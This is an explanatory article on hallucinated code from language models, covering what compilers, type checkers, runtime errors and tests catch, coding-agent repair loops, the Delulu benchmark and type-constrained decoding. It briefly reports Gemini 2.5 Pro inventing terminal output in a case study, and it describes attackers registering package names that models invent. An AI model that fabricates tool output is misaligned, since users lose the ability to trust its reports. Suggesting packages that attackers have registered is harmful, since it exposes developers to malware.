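# What compilers, type checkers and tests can and cannot catch in hallucinated code

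## When a program finds out that a name does not exist

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, write code as they write prose, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, each likely to follow what came before. Most programs use libraries, which are collections of functions that other programmers have published, so a model that writes code has to name those functions and supply the settings they take. It sometimes gets these wrong, for example by calling a function that no library contains, importing a package that nobody ever published, or using a real function as though it did something else. Researchers call this hallucination, the word they already used for invented facts and citations in prose.

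An invented function name usually stops the program, at the latest when the computer reaches the line that uses it. An invented book title can stay in an essay for years because no machine has to act on it. Whether a mistake in code is caught this way depends on when the language's tools look up names, and on whether the mistake is in a name at all. The common view that code is the one kind of model output that checks itself therefore holds only in some cases.

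### A narrow and a broad sense of the word

Researchers disagree about how broadly to define "hallucination." *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) reviews five classifications from earlier work. For most purposes, the disagreement is between a narrow sense and a broad one.

*An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) uses "hallucination" in the narrow sense. It borrows a textbook definition, a response "not faithful to the facts of the world", and for code it takes the facts to be the libraries that exist, their interfaces and any context the user supplied. Hallucinations include libraries that do not exist, functions or parameters that a library lacks, and values of the wrong data type where the library's interface states the right one. The paper excludes syntax errors, which it compares to grammatical slips.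 Its shorter definition is code that would work if the imagined functions or arguments existed.

The central case of hallucination in the narrow sense is the *fabricated reference*, where generated code names a package, module, function, method or parameter that does not exist in the version in use. This includes functions that a library has removed as well as those that never existed.

*CodeHalu* (Tian, Yan and colleagues, 2024) uses "hallucination" in the broad sense, to mean any code that looks plausible but cannot execute as expected or fails to meet the requirements. It counts errors that stop a program as only some of these hallucinations, and its "logic deviation" category includes programs that run to the end but return the wrong answer. *CodeTD* (2026) drops the plausibility requirement and counts all functionally incorrect code, whatever the cause.

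Applying the broad sense requires knowing what the code was supposed to do. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gives as an example of faulty logic a few lines that return x when x is positive and −x otherwise. Those lines correctly compute an absolute value, so they are wrong only if the request was for something else. The narrow sense is difficult to measure. Miranda-Pena and colleagues count an "imaginary feature" only when the code fails with one of four Python errors, so they miss any invented setting that a function accepts without raising an error.

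Code that uses only real names but relies on behaviour they do not have is *fabricated semantics*, and the two camps would classify it differently. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) proposes testing such borderline cases by asking whether a perfect debugger could fix the code without changing what it is grounded in. A debugger could fix a loop that stops one step too early, so that fault is an ordinary error. Debugging cannot fix an import of `torchtext.secure_tokenizers`, a module that does not exist, so someone has to replace the import. The test does not clearly settle cases where a real function is used for the wrong purpose. *Refusing the Impossible* calls the choice an error if the function could satisfy the requirement on some reading, and a hallucination if the model's output attributes behaviour to the function that it does not have.

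### What each stage of checking can ask

Parsing comes first. The parser checks whether the text of the program follows the grammar of the language, such as whether brackets close and whether a condition has a body. It cannot check whether names refer to anything, so a line that imports a nonsense word still parses. Models seldom make syntax errors. Tian and colleagues ran 105,958 code samples from 16 models and found syntax errors from only nine of the models, at an average rate of 0.002. However, Miranda-Pena and colleagues found rates of up to 15.6% among the stronger models they tested, mostly where a model had mixed explanatory prose into its code.

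*Name resolution* is the step at which a compiler or interpreter looks up what a name refers to. (A compiler translates the whole program before it runs; an interpreter executes it directly.) Java and Rust resolve names during compilation. Python is a *dynamic language*, one that looks up most names and types only while the program runs. The Python documentation's *Execution model* gives an example that sets `i` to 10, defines a function that prints `i`, sets `i` to 42 and then calls the function. It prints 42 because Python looks up `i` when the function is called. For the same reason, Python accepts the definition of a function that uses an undefined name. *Free variables (and dangers thereof)*, a University of Vermont text for students, warns that such a function seems fine when the programmer defines it and fails when something calls it. One small exception is Python's `nonlocal` statement,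 which lets an inner function change a variable of the function around it and triggers an error at compile time if no such variable exists.

A lookup that succeeds settles only that the name refers to something. It leaves open whether the programmer wanted that thing or another.

Looking up a method is harder than looking up a variable, because a method belongs to an object and the checker has to determine what kind of object it is. *Hallucination Inspector* (2026), a tool that checks model-written updates of code from an old library interface to a new one, handles the two problems separately. It detects a "phantom symbol", such as the constant `CONTENT_TYPE_STREAM` that a model made up for Android's audio settings, by searching the documentation for the name. For a method call, it first works out the object's class and then searches that class's documentation. It can therefore also catch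 a real method called on the wrong object, which a search for the name alone would miss.

Type checking generalises that second procedure. A type is a kind of value, such as a number, a piece of text or a list, and a type checker checks whether each operation suits the types of the values it receives. Java and Rust build this into compilation. Python programmers can add it with a separate program such as mypy or pyright, which does *static checking*, meaning that it examines code without running it. These tools rely on annotations, which are labels that serve "by convention as a type hint", in the words of the Python documentation, and on *type stubs*, which are files that list a library's functions and the types they take and return. Researchers score such a checker by its *precision*, the share of its warnings that are right, and its *recall*, the share of real faults that it flags. A type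 checker cannot determine whether a value of the right type is the right value. If a function takes a width and a height, both numbers, the checker accepts them in either order.

When a program's packages are installed, the installer checks whether a public registry has a package under each requested name, but it cannot check whether that package is the one the code needs. Miranda-Pena and colleagues warn that an attacker who notices that models often invent a certain package name can publish malicious code under it. The invented name then installs without an error. Importing is a separate step, which checks whether the module is present on the machine and contains the names the program imports from it. This check fails for a real package that has not been installed, as well as for an invented one.

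Python traditionally loads a module as soon as it reaches the `import` line, which programmers put at the top of the file, so importing an invented module tends to fail within the first second. Python 3.15 adds a keyword, `lazy`, that delays loading a module until the program first uses its name, according to a tutorial on the programming site Real Python. If a module imported this way doesn't exist, the error appears only at that first use, which may happen late in a run or not at all.

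Running a line of code tests whether its operations work on the current values. This catches many errors, but only on the lines that the run reaches. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) observe in *Hallucination by Code Generation LLMs* that some hallucinations appear only on specific execution paths and can therefore stay in a codebase unnoticed. Running without an error is also weak evidence that a result makes sense. For example, if a Python program slices the first hundred items from a list of three, it gets those three items and no error.

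Testing is the only stage that compares the result with what somebody wanted. A test runs the program on a chosen input and uses a *test oracle* to decide whether the output is right. In the work of Tian and colleagues, the oracle is an expected output stored with each input. A test can't catch errors on inputs that its writer left out, or reveal that the expectation itself was wrong. Often there are no usable tests. *CodeTD*, which tries to judge code before execution, notes that tests may be missing, incomplete, too expensive, or unsafe to run on code that nobody trusts yet.

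### The errors Python raises

Python reports a failed lookup by raising an exception, an error that halts the program unless the surrounding code handles it. The Python documentation's *Built-in Exceptions* defines the five classes relevant here.

- `ModuleNotFoundError` means that an `import` statement could not locate the module.
- `ImportError` is the wider class to which `ModuleNotFoundError` belongs. It also covers a module that exists but lacks the name that the code tries to import from it.
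- `AttributeError` means that a lookup after a dot failed, as in `prices.smooth()` when `prices` has no `smooth`.
- `NameError` means that Python could not find a bare name, one with no dot in front of it.
- `TypeError` means that an operation or function met an object of the wrong type. Python raises it as well when a call passes a *keyword argument*, a value passed by parameter name as in `width=3`, that the function does not define.

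*Delulu* (2026), a benchmark in which models fill gaps in existing code, bases its categories on the errors that hallucinations cause: invented methods lead to `AttributeError`, invented parameters to `TypeError`, undefined variables to `NameError` and invented modules to `ImportError`. Running the code therefore confirms each fault, but the benchmark covers only faults that raise errors. Extending it to other faults is the main item on its roadmap.

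An error class identifies which lookup failed, but not why. Miranda-Pena and colleagues illustrate four of the classes with model-written code, and each example uses a name that is or was real. One passes `suffixes` to the pandas function `DataFrame`, which has no such parameter, though the pandas function `merge` does. Another calls `tf.Session`, which was standard in the first version of the TensorFlow library but was removed from the second. A third imports `joblib` from a part of scikit-learn that no longer contains it. The last imports `numpy_indexed`, a real package that was not installed in the test environment. For the person running the code, all four are effectively fabricated references, but a study that counts errors of these classes counts outdated knowledge and missing installations along with pure invention.

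An exception handler can also hide the error. If it catches every exception and continues with a default value, a call to an invented method causes a *silent failure*, in which the program finishes without reporting an error but gives a wrong result.

### Five languages

Ordinary tools reject an invented name at different stages in different languages. The table shows the stage for each language, with no optional checkers added.

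| Language | Unknown module | Unknown method | Unknown parameter | Unknown variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | At import | When the call runs | When the call runs, unless the function takes any keyword | When the line runs |
| JavaScript | While the program loads, or when the line runs with the older `require` | When the call runs | Never | When the line runs |
| TypeScript | Type check | Type check | Type check | Type check |
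| Java | Compilation | Compilation | Compilation | Compilation |
| Rust | Compilation | Compilation | Compilation | Compilation |

The mistake in the parameter column differs by language because only Python in this group has keyword arguments. JavaScript programmers usually pass settings as a bundle of named options, and the language ignores any option the function never reads, just as it ignores extra arguments. Libraries can check for unknown options, but the language doesn't require them to. TypeScript, which adds a type checker to JavaScript, flags an unknown option if the programmer writes it directly in the call. In Java and Rust, the corresponding mistake is an extra argument, which the compiler rejects.

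TypeScript's row also has exceptions. The checker needs type information, a programmer can turn off checking for any value by declaring its type as `any`, and by default the compiler produces runnable JavaScript even when it reports errors. Java code can avoid the compiler's check through reflection, which looks up a method from a string while the program runs.

Models still invent names in languages that reject them early. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* studies models making up packages ("crates") for Rust, the strictest language in the table. Early rejection affects whether a programmer finds the mistake during development or a user runs into it months later.

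### One program, four faults

The following Python program is meant to average a list of readings, round the average to a whole number, and label it with the data file's name without the `.csv` ending. It contains four faults.

```python
from statistics.fast import fmean

def show(value, **options):
    return f"{value:.{options.get('digits', 2)}f}"

def summarise(filename, readings):
    if None in readings:
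        readings = readings.drop_missing()
    average = show(fmean(readings), digit=0)
    return filename.rstrip(".csv") + ": " + average

print(summarise("data.csv", [20.5, 21.0, 22.0]))
```

The code parses without errors. A type checker flags the opening line because Python's standard library has a `statistics` module but no `statistics.fast`. Without a checker, the program stops immediately at the import with a `ModuleNotFoundError`. The fix takes seconds because `fmean` is a real function in `statistics` itself.

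With that line corrected, the program runs and prints `data: 21.17`. It still contains a call to `drop_missing`, a method that Python lists do not have, but that call runs only when a reading is missing. When a sensor fails and a `None` enters the list, the program stops with an `AttributeError`. A type checker could have warned about the call earlier if the programmer had annotated `readings` as a list, but it cannot determine the type from the code as it stands.

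The output should have been `data: 21`. The function `show` has an option called `digits`, but the call passes `digit`. Because the two asterisks before `options` make Python accept any keyword, `show` ignores `digit=0` and uses its default of two decimal places. Neither Python nor a type checker reports an error, since the call is legal. But the mistake appears in every line of output, so a single test that checks for `data: 21` catches it.

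The same test does not catch the remaining fault. `rstrip` is a real method, and the call uses the right argument and return types. But the method strips any run of the characters in its argument from the right, here the full stop and the letters c, s and v in any order, rather than removing that exact ending. It turns `data.csv` into `data`, but `prices.csv` into `price`. No check before testing would reject this line, and a test catches the fault only if its author picks a file name whose last letter before the extension is c, s or v and works out the expected label independently. An author who also assumes that `rstrip` removes an exact ending has no reason to look for such a name.

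## The view that running the code exposes invented names

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) argues in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes* that invented methods and libraries are the least harmful hallucinations a language model can produce. Developers who try a model for coding often complain about them, and some lose confidence in the tool as a result. But an invented method causes an error as soon as the program calls it, so running the code gives developers what Willison calls "a powerful form of fact checking for free". They can then correct the line themselves or paste the error into the model and let it write a corrected version. To catch an invented fact in prose, readers have to suspect the sentence, know how to check it and take the time to do so, and if they miss it they may pass it on under their own name.

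The argument is strong partly because the check needs no judgement. A human reviewer may accept an invented method because its name fits the style of the library, but the lookup will still fail. The developer doesn't need to know the library or suspect a mistake. The error also comes with a line number, so the developer has little searching to do.

Willison uses "hallucination" only for references that do not exist and treats bugs and other mistakes separately, so his claim is narrower than his title may suggest. He considers those other mistakes the real risk, because no compiler or interpreter catches them immediately and they "happen all the time". Model-written code tends to have sensible variable names, convincing comments and a tidy structure, which can make a reader less careful, as fluent prose can. He recommends that a person run the program and watch it do the right thing, because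 neither careful review nor a comprehensive set of automated tests will prove that it does. He has nearly always regretted assuming that code worked without executing it, and one of his examples is a branch that the program seldom takes. An invented method can go unnoticed in such a branch, as the call to `drop_missing` did in the program that averages readings. His statement that hallucinated methods become obvious as soon as the code runs therefore holds only for the lines that the run reaches.

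The word "free" also needs qualifying, because fixing the error may take work even though finding it takes almost none. Communications of the ACM's *Nonsense and Malicious Packages* agrees with Willison that hallucinations are easier to spot in code than in prose. It also quotes Michael Pradel, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, who says repairing hallucinated code can take a developer longer than writing the code by hand. Pradel says companies with private code are especially exposed because public models were not trained on the functions their programmers use.

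### How coding agents repair their own errors

Much of the repair no longer needs a person. According to Willison's *Agentic manual testing*, a coding agent differs from a model that only produces code in that it can run its own programs. The agent consists of a language model and a *harness*, which is ordinary software that sends text to the model and runs the commands in its output. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Michael Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. For the same averaging program, whose first line imports the non-existent `statistics.fast`, the cycle would go as follows.

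1. The harness puts the user's request, its own instructions and a list of available tools into a prompt and sends it to the model.
2. The model's output contains the program and a request to save it and run it.
3. The harness runs the program. Python stops at the first line with a `ModuleNotFoundError` that names `statistics.fast`.
4. The harness appends this error to the prompt and queries the model again. A model keeps nothing between queries, as Willison, in *How coding agents work*, explains, so the harness resends the whole exchange, including the faulty program.
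5. The model's new output imports `fmean` from `statistics` and requests another run.
6. The cycle repeats until the model's output contains no further request, only a message to the user.

The error message helps because it becomes part of the text the model uses to predict its next tokens. But in this example, the second run prints `data: 21.17` and ends normally. The model may or may not detect that the average should have been a whole number. Nothing in the output marks 21.17 as wrong, so the cycle can end with three of the four faults still in the program.

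A loop that runs code and repairs its errors can recover from a bad repair. *Self-Refining Topology Optimization via an LLM-Based Multi-Agent Framework* (2026) describes a system that writes programs for an engineering problem, with one model writing the code and another reviewing the results of running it. Undefined library functions and invalid argument lists appear only when the code runs, since nobody can find them by reading the specification. In one case the reviewer's suggestion caused a new error instead of fixing the old one. The next run exposed the new error, and the loop eventually produced a working program. This recovery depends on the bad repair raising an error of its own. If a repair merely suppresses the error, for instance by catching the exception and carrying on, the next run looks like a success.

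Missing names also seem to be among the easier errors to repair. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) fed errors back to models that were solving short programming problems and counted how often the repair worked. Models fixed about 77% of name errors and 66% of syntax errors, but only about 45% of assertion errors on HumanEval, a standard set of Python problems. An assertion error means that the program ran and a test found the wrong output. On MBPP, which has shorter problems, models fixed about 63% of assertion errors. The paper's explanation is that a name error identifies what is missing, whereas a failed assertion gives little indication of what went wrong. But name errors also include undefined variables, and a forgotten variable is probably easier to fix than an invented library function, so the 77% may overstate how often models can repair invented names.

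Even a clear error message identifies only the invented name, so the model still has to find the right one. According to Communications of the ACM, De-Hallucinator, a tool by Pradel and his colleague Aryaz Eghbali, searches the project for real functions with names similar to the invented one and adds them to the prompt for the next attempt. A tool can also add a type checker's warnings to the prompt before any code runs.

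The model also has to respond to what the harness returns. Surge AI, a company that sells training data to model developers, published a case study comparing three agents on a single task. Claude Sonnet 4 made wrong assumptions early on but changed course when it met runtime errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro filled gaps with invented classes and methods, then invented terminal output, and gave up after dozens of turns. One task is weak evidence of how the models compare, but it does show that running the code stops being a check when the model makes up the output.

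Agents often run code, but this may help less than one would expect. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, examined 7,745 public records of agents fixing bugs in real Python projects and found an average of 8.8 test runs per task. They then gave three agents 200 such bugs under different rules. In one condition, the agents could run whatever they liked. In another, the researchers told them not to run the project's tests or scripts and left out the packages the project needed. The two commercial agents, Claude Code and Codex, fixed only 1.25 percentage points more bugs with free execution, a difference that was not statistically significant. Without execution, Claude Code used less than half as many tokens.

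This result is not evidence against Willison's mechanism, because Lin and colleagues counted fixed bugs, not invented names. It may mean that strong models rarely invent names when they can read the real ones in the surrounding project. That would fit their finding that the commercial agents finished 54–66% of cases with a single edit. Running the code could matter far more for new code that uses an unfamiliar library.

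### Running code compared with reading it

The best support for Willison's view is *Delulu*, the benchmark from May 2026 that sorts fabricated references by the errors they cause. Its 1,951 samples cover invented methods, parameters, variables and imports in Python, TypeScript, Java, Go, Rust, C# and C++. Each sample is a pair of source files that differ in one place, where the first has the original code from a public repository and the second has a fabrication. In one pair, the original imports from `PIL`, an image library, and the altered version imports from `Pillow`. That mistake is easy to make because programmers install the library as Pillow, but there is no module called `Pillow`, so the import fails and Python stops.

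The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, produced all of these fabrications by instructing Claude Sonnet 4.5 to replace a real name with a plausible invented one and change nothing else. Four other models then reviewed the pairs of original and altered code. The researchers favoured difficult pairs, meaning those where at least one reviewer accepted the fabrication or at least two rejected the original.

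The researchers then confirmed each fabrication by running the code. They put both versions into a container, an isolated environment with the language's tools and the packages that the file imports. The original had to run without errors, and the altered file had to fail with the error that belongs to its category, such as `AttributeError` for an invented method in Python or the equivalent compiler error in Java and Rust. The original served as a control, because if it ran in the same container, no package was missing and the altered name must have caused the error.

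Only about 5% of the collected files could run without other files from their repositories. About 40% of the pairs made from those files passed at the first attempt, and about 75% passed after Claude Sonnet proposed fixes to the containers, such as installing a missing system library. Three experienced engineers reviewed the remaining 1,957 pairs. They rejected six and edited 207, and the researchers then reran the edited pairs.

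The researchers then tested how well models could identify fabrications by reading alone. Eight models from OpenAI and Anthropic judged each version separately, and a model got a pair right only if it accepted the original and rejected the fabrication. A model that accepts everything scores zero, and one that guesses at random scores about 25%. The table gives the results for four of the eight.

| Judge | All pairs | Imports | Methods | Parameters | Variables |
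|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 92.1% | 83.4% | 94.6% | 91.1% | 98.1% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 88.2% | 75.4% | 92.7% | 87.2% | 96.2% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 85.8% | 80.3% | 78.4% | 88.5% | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.3% | 48.7% | 54.6% | 46.1% | 58.0% |

Claude 4.5 Opus accepted 98.2% of the originals but rejected only 93.8% of the fabrications, so most of its mistakes were fabrications it let through. Undefined variables were the easiest category for every judge. A careful reader can find them from the file alone by checking whether anything defines the variable. Checking an import requires knowing which modules exist, which the file does not show. *Delulu* describes imports as the hardest category for every judge, but by its own figures that is true of only five of the eight. The other three did worse on methods or parameters. The weakness with imports still supports Willison, because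 Python searches the machine for the module when it runs an import, so the result does not depend on what a model or a person remembers.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the judges, because the researchers had selected fabrications that were hard to spot by reading. The panel used to select them included one of the judges, GPT-5.2-Codex. Newer models have since come out and may do better.

A more serious limitation is that the researchers discarded every pair whose altered file failed to raise the expected error, so execution catches every fabrication in the benchmark by design. *Delulu* therefore cannot show that all fabrications raise errors, or what share of them do. The reported 75% pass rate does not give that share, because it does not separate fabrications that ran cleanly from containers that nobody managed to repair.

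The filter left only 22 invented parameters among the 374 Python samples, the smallest number for any combination of language and category. The researchers explain that many Python functions accept arbitrary keyword arguments without raising a `TypeError`, which left few places in real Python code where a fabrication would fail. The filter must also have removed Python pairs in which the invented method appears in a function that the file never calls.

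The benchmark applies the same criterion to models that write code. The researchers asked 11 openly available models to fill in the missing code, and the only test was whether the file compiled and ran without errors. The best model had a *pass@1*, the share of tasks passed on a single attempt, of 84.5%. Code that runs but computes the wrong thing also passes, so the failures give a lower bound on hallucination, as the paper acknowledges.

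*Delulu* therefore supports a conditional version of Willison's claim. When a fabricated name raises an error, running the code exposes it, whereas the best judge, reading the same two files, was wrong on about one pair in thirteen.

### What an invented name may indicate about the rest of the code

Chris Krycho responded to Willison a week later in *Yes, Hallucinations are the “Least Dangerous”—Exactly*. He agrees that obvious fabrications are the least dangerous errors, but thinks this is a reason to take them more seriously. Whether a method exists is among the most basic facts about a program, and a programmer can look it up without running anything. Krycho argues that a tool that gets this wrong will certainly get subtler things wrong, including faults that appear only once the software is in use. He therefore thinks developers are right to lose confidence in the tool at the first invented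 method. He leaves open whether experienced programmers can still use such a tool productively, but thinks they must lose that confidence first.

In a footnote, Krycho objects to the word "hallucination" because it suggests that a model works differently when it is wrong than when it is right. This objection strengthens his inference, because if the same process produces the invented method and the lines around it, the invented method is evidence of how reliable that process is.

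Willison's own writing already contains much of a reply. He agrees that subtler mistakes are common, and concludes that developers should test everything, whether or not they have seen an invented name. In *Your job is to deliver code you have proven to work*, Willison (2025) requires developers to see the code do the right thing, then add an automated test that fails if somebody removes the change. If a developer does this every time, finding an invented method doesn't change how closely they check the code around it. Willison would probably add that such a developer has no reason to abandon a tool over the errors that are easiest to catch.

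The two hardly disagree about models in general, since both expect hidden errors. Krycho's inference would have more practical value if it held for individual programs, so that code with an invented method was more likely to contain other faults than code without one. That would matter to most programmers, who have too little time to test everything. Researchers could measure this, but neither author offers data on it.

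A coding agent that fixes its invented names before anyone sees the code removes the evidence that would have alarmed Krycho's developer, and may leave subtler faults in place. Lin and colleagues recorded failures consistent with this. In 81–100% of the cases where the two stronger agents, both commercial, failed to fix a bug, the patch had passed the agent's own checks before failing the benchmark's official tests. The figure was 11% for the third agent, which used the older and smaller model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

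### A name that exists and the name that was meant

In one *Delulu* example, the original code calls `route` with a web address and the altered code calls `endpoint`, which the benchmark wrongly classifies as an invented method. The paper gives the error as `endpoint() got an unexpected keyword argument 'defaults'`, which Python can report only about a function it has found. The code looks like a program for Flask, a Python web framework in which `endpoint` is a real method that labels a function without giving it an address. The run failed only because the original line passed `defaults`, which `endpoint` does not accept. Without that argument, the program would have started normally, but no function would have handled the web address.

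An invented package name can also become real later, because anyone may register an unused name. A successful import therefore shows only that somebody has registered the name. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *Package Hallucinations*, collected 205,474 invented package names from 16 models. About 45% of the names came back every time the researchers repeated the prompt, so an attacker can find out in advance which names are worth registering. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) found that models from 2026 still invent packages, at rates of 3.6–5.0%, and that other people had registered some of the invented names, at least one of them with malware. Spracklen and colleagues point out that checking names against a list of existing packages gives no protection once an attacker has registered a malicious package, because that package is then on the list. Running the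 code is then worse than not checking, because installing or importing a package can execute whatever its publisher put into it.

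## The view that stronger types are the answer

Running a program exposes an invented name only if the run reaches the line that uses it. The compiler for a statically typed language works out the type of every value and checks every line against those types before the program runs. A Java or Rust version of the program that averages readings would not compile, because `readings` would be a list and lists have no `drop_missing` method.

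The error also comes before the program runs. Suppose a script moves a thousand customer files to a new folder and then calls an invented function to record the move. In Python, the files move, the program stops, and somebody has to work out which records are missing. In Rust, the script doesn't compile, so no files move. However, a Rust package may include a build script that runs during compilation, so a malicious package can do damage then.

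AI tools increase the amount of code that no one on a team wrote. In GitHub's *Why AI is pushing developers toward typed languages* (2025), Cassidy Williams, a senior director at the code-hosting company who likes untyped languages for her own side projects, argues that types then serve as a shared contract between developers, frameworks and AI tools. GitHub's *How AI is reshaping developer choice (and Octoverse data proves it)* adds that types leave a model fewer ways to go wrong. A JavaScript variable could hold anything, but the TypeScript declaration `x: string` rules out every operation that text does not support.

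GitHub also cites TypeScript's growing popularity. By August 2025 TypeScript had overtaken both Python and JavaScript as the most used language on the site, with about 2.6 million contributors, 66% more than a year earlier. GitHub's *TypeScript’s rise in the AI era* (2025) presents this as a move towards languages that make AI-assisted coding more reliable. Williams acknowledges that the evidence for this link is only a correlation, and she also attributes the growth to several popular web frameworks that now set up new projects in TypeScript by default. GitHub's *TypeScript, Python, and the AI feedback loop changing software development* notes that Python still dominates AI work. GitHub has an interest in TypeScript's success because its owner, Microsoft, develops the language.

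Williams's most striking number is that 94% of the compilation errors in model-written code are type errors. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) measured this on TypeScript programs in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, and the other 6% were syntax errors. Williams then asks readers to imagine their projects if "94% of your failures went away", but compilation errors are only some of the failures. A program can compile and still return the wrong answer, as most of the failing programs in that study did.

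The 94% covers type errors of many kinds, not just invented names. In one example from Mündler and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B translated a Python program that splits a sentence into words into TypeScript and kept the call `split()` without an argument. Python splits at spaces by default, but TypeScript requires an argument, so the compiler rejects the call. This example supports the case for types, because plain JavaScript would have accepted the call and returned the whole sentence as a single item, without any error.

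### Blocking a type error while the model writes

A compiler normally checks a program after it is written. *Constrained decoding* checks the program while it is being generated, by blocking any next token that would make the output break a given set of rules. Mündler and colleagues apply this technique to types.

1. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary.
2. The software draws one token according to those probabilities.
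3. A component called the *completion engine* checks whether the program so far, with this token added, could still grow into a valid program.
4. If it could, the software keeps the token. If not, the software sets that token's probability to zero and draws again, without querying the model a second time.
5. The program may end only at a point where the text is already a valid program.

Earlier systems did the same for grammar, which can prevent only the small share of errors that are syntax errors. Extending the method to types is difficult because of the third step. Mündler and colleagues explain the problem with an unfinished function that decides whether a piece of text is a whole number:

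```typescript
function is_int(text: string): boolean {
  const num = Number(text);
  return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
```

An ordinary type checker is no use here because it reports an error for this fragment and almost any other unfinished program, since brackets are open and statements are missing. It checks whether a text *s* belongs to *L*, the set of well-typed programs, whereas the completion engine has to check whether *s* belongs to the *prefix language* of *L*, the set of texts that can be completed into a program in *L* by adding some continuation *s′*.

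The fragment can still be completed without a type error. `parseInt` expects text and `num` is a number, but the argument is unfinished, and some continuations would turn it into text. The table shows five possible continuations and how the two kinds of constraint treat them.

| Continuation | Grammar only | Grammar and types | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| `;` | Rejected | Rejected | The bracket of the call is still open |
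| `ber` | Accepted | Rejected | Nothing declares a variable called `number` |
| `()` | Accepted | Rejected | `num` is a number, and a program cannot call a number |
| `, 10)` | Accepted | Rejected | It ends the argument while the argument is still a number |
| `.toString()` | Accepted | Accepted | It turns the number into text |

When unconstrained, CodeLlama 34B wrote `, 10)`, and the program did not compile. With the type constraint, it wrote `.toString()` and completed the function correctly.

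To make these decisions, Mündler and colleagues built an automaton, a machine that reads the program one character at a time and moves between states. Each state records what the machine is reading, such as the first argument of `parseInt`, together with the variables declared so far and the type the argument must have. The design has to guarantee the *prefix property*, which means that from every state the machine can reach, some further text leads to a complete, valid program. The completion engine can then accept a partial program exactly when reading it leaves the machine in at least one state.

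The method blocks fabricated references by limiting the paths in its automaton. Where a variable name may appear, the paths cover only names that the program has declared or the language provides. After a dot, they cover only members of the object's type. If a model starts to write `prices.smooth()` and no member of `prices` begins with `smo`, the engine rejects the text by the first `o` at the latest.

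The hardest part is checking whether an unfinished expression can still reach the required type. The engine does this by searching a graph in which each node is a type and each edge is an operation that turns one type into another. In the example, the search starts at "number". Accessing the member `toString` leads to the type "function that takes nothing and returns text", and calling that function leads to "text", the required type. The search also finds a longer route through `num.isFinite().toString()`. Both `.toString` and `.isFinite` are therefore acceptable continuations, and the model's probabilities determine which one is used.

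Unfinished names complicate the search. If a program has declared `x` as a number and `xy` as text, a model that has written `x` may be partway through writing `xy`, so the engine has to start from both types.

The search could also go on forever. TypeScript values have a member `valueOf`, which returns a value of the same type, so a program can build an endless chain of functions that return functions. To avoid this, the engine marks each type it has visited and skips types more complicated than the start and the goal, unless they lead to a basic type it has not seen yet. Mündler and colleagues prove that any route the search finds is valid, though it may miss a route that goes through a skipped type. Every program the constrained model completes is therefore well typed, at least in the simplified language of the proof, but the model cannot write every well-typed program.

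### Fewer compilation errors, slightly more correct programs

Mündler and colleagues tested the method on TypeScript versions of HumanEval and MBPP, using six openly available models with 2 to 34 billion parameters. The models had three tasks: writing a function from a description, translating one from Python, and repairing one that did not compile. On the first two tasks, the constraint reduced compilation errors by 75.3% on HumanEval and 52.1% on MBPP. Preventing every syntax error would have reduced compilation errors by only 9.0% and 4.9%.

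The gain in correct programs was much smaller. The share of programs that passed their tests rose by 3.5% in relative terms for new functions and by 5.0% or 5.5% for translation (both figures appear in the paper). For new functions, the rise was 0.3 to 3.4 percentage points, depending on the model and benchmark. The table shows results for four of the models on new functions from HumanEval, with 636 attempts per model.

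| Model | Failed to compile, unconstrained | Failed to compile, constrained | Passed tests, unconstrained | Passed tests, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 103 | 44 | 29.1% | 30.2% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 86 | 28 | 41.0% | 43.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 15 | 2 | 69.5% | 71.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 17 | 2 | 79.6% | 81.8% |

Type constraints could do little for the strongest model, Qwen2.5 32B. About 130 of its 636 attempts failed, but only 17 of those failed to compile. Correcting all 17 would have raised its pass rate only to 82.3%, and the actual rate with the constraint came close to that. The other 113 or so failures were well-typed programs that gave wrong results or crashed, which a type constraint cannot fix.

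Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model, had far more compilation errors to fix, but fixing them seldom produced a correct program. With the constraint, 59 more of its attempts compiled, but only about 7 more passed the tests. A model that makes a type error often gets the rest of the solution wrong too. This fits Krycho's argument that a basic mistake is a warning about the surrounding code, although for Qwen2.5 32B nearly all the programs that the constraint repaired were correct.

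Blocking a wrong name also doesn't give the model the right one. In one failure that Mündler and colleagues show, CodeLlama 34B was about to call `.sort` on a number, which has no such method. The engine blocked the call, and the model generated `.toString` instead. It then added one operation after another to the same expression until it reached its limit, without finishing the program. Most of the remaining compilation errors came from generations that got stuck in this way.

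The repair task showed the largest gain, with an average relative increase of 37% in correct programs. Every program in that task starts with a compilation error, so type checking can help more. The extra checking made generation about 39% slower on HumanEval and 52% slower on MBPP, in a prototype that the researchers had not optimised for speed.

The experiment provides little evidence about invented packages and library functions, because the benchmark problems are self-contained puzzles that need almost nothing beyond the language itself and the prototype does not support library imports in general. The same mechanism could block these inventions if the engine had the libraries' type information. The study also counts every program that does not compile as incorrect, although some would have worked. JavaScript converts a number to text when `parseInt` receives one, so CodeLlama's rejected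 line would have run and given the same answer as the accepted one.

### When the constraint rejects correct code

A constraint that rejects some valid programs is *incomplete*. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects the code that models generate. They used the TypeScript constraint and the six models from Mündler and colleagues, and had each model attempt the 159 HumanEval problems with and without the constraint. They repeated this ten times at each of three temperatures, which control how randomly a model chooses tokens. The weakest and strongest models also attempted 390 MBPP problems. In total, they compared about 104,000 programs.

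Unconstrained models produced more correct programs in every configuration, and the difference was statistically significant in all but two. The table shows the share of HumanEval programs that passed all their tests at the lowest temperature, and the share of constrained attempts that ran out of time or tokens. Almost no unconstrained attempts ran out of either.

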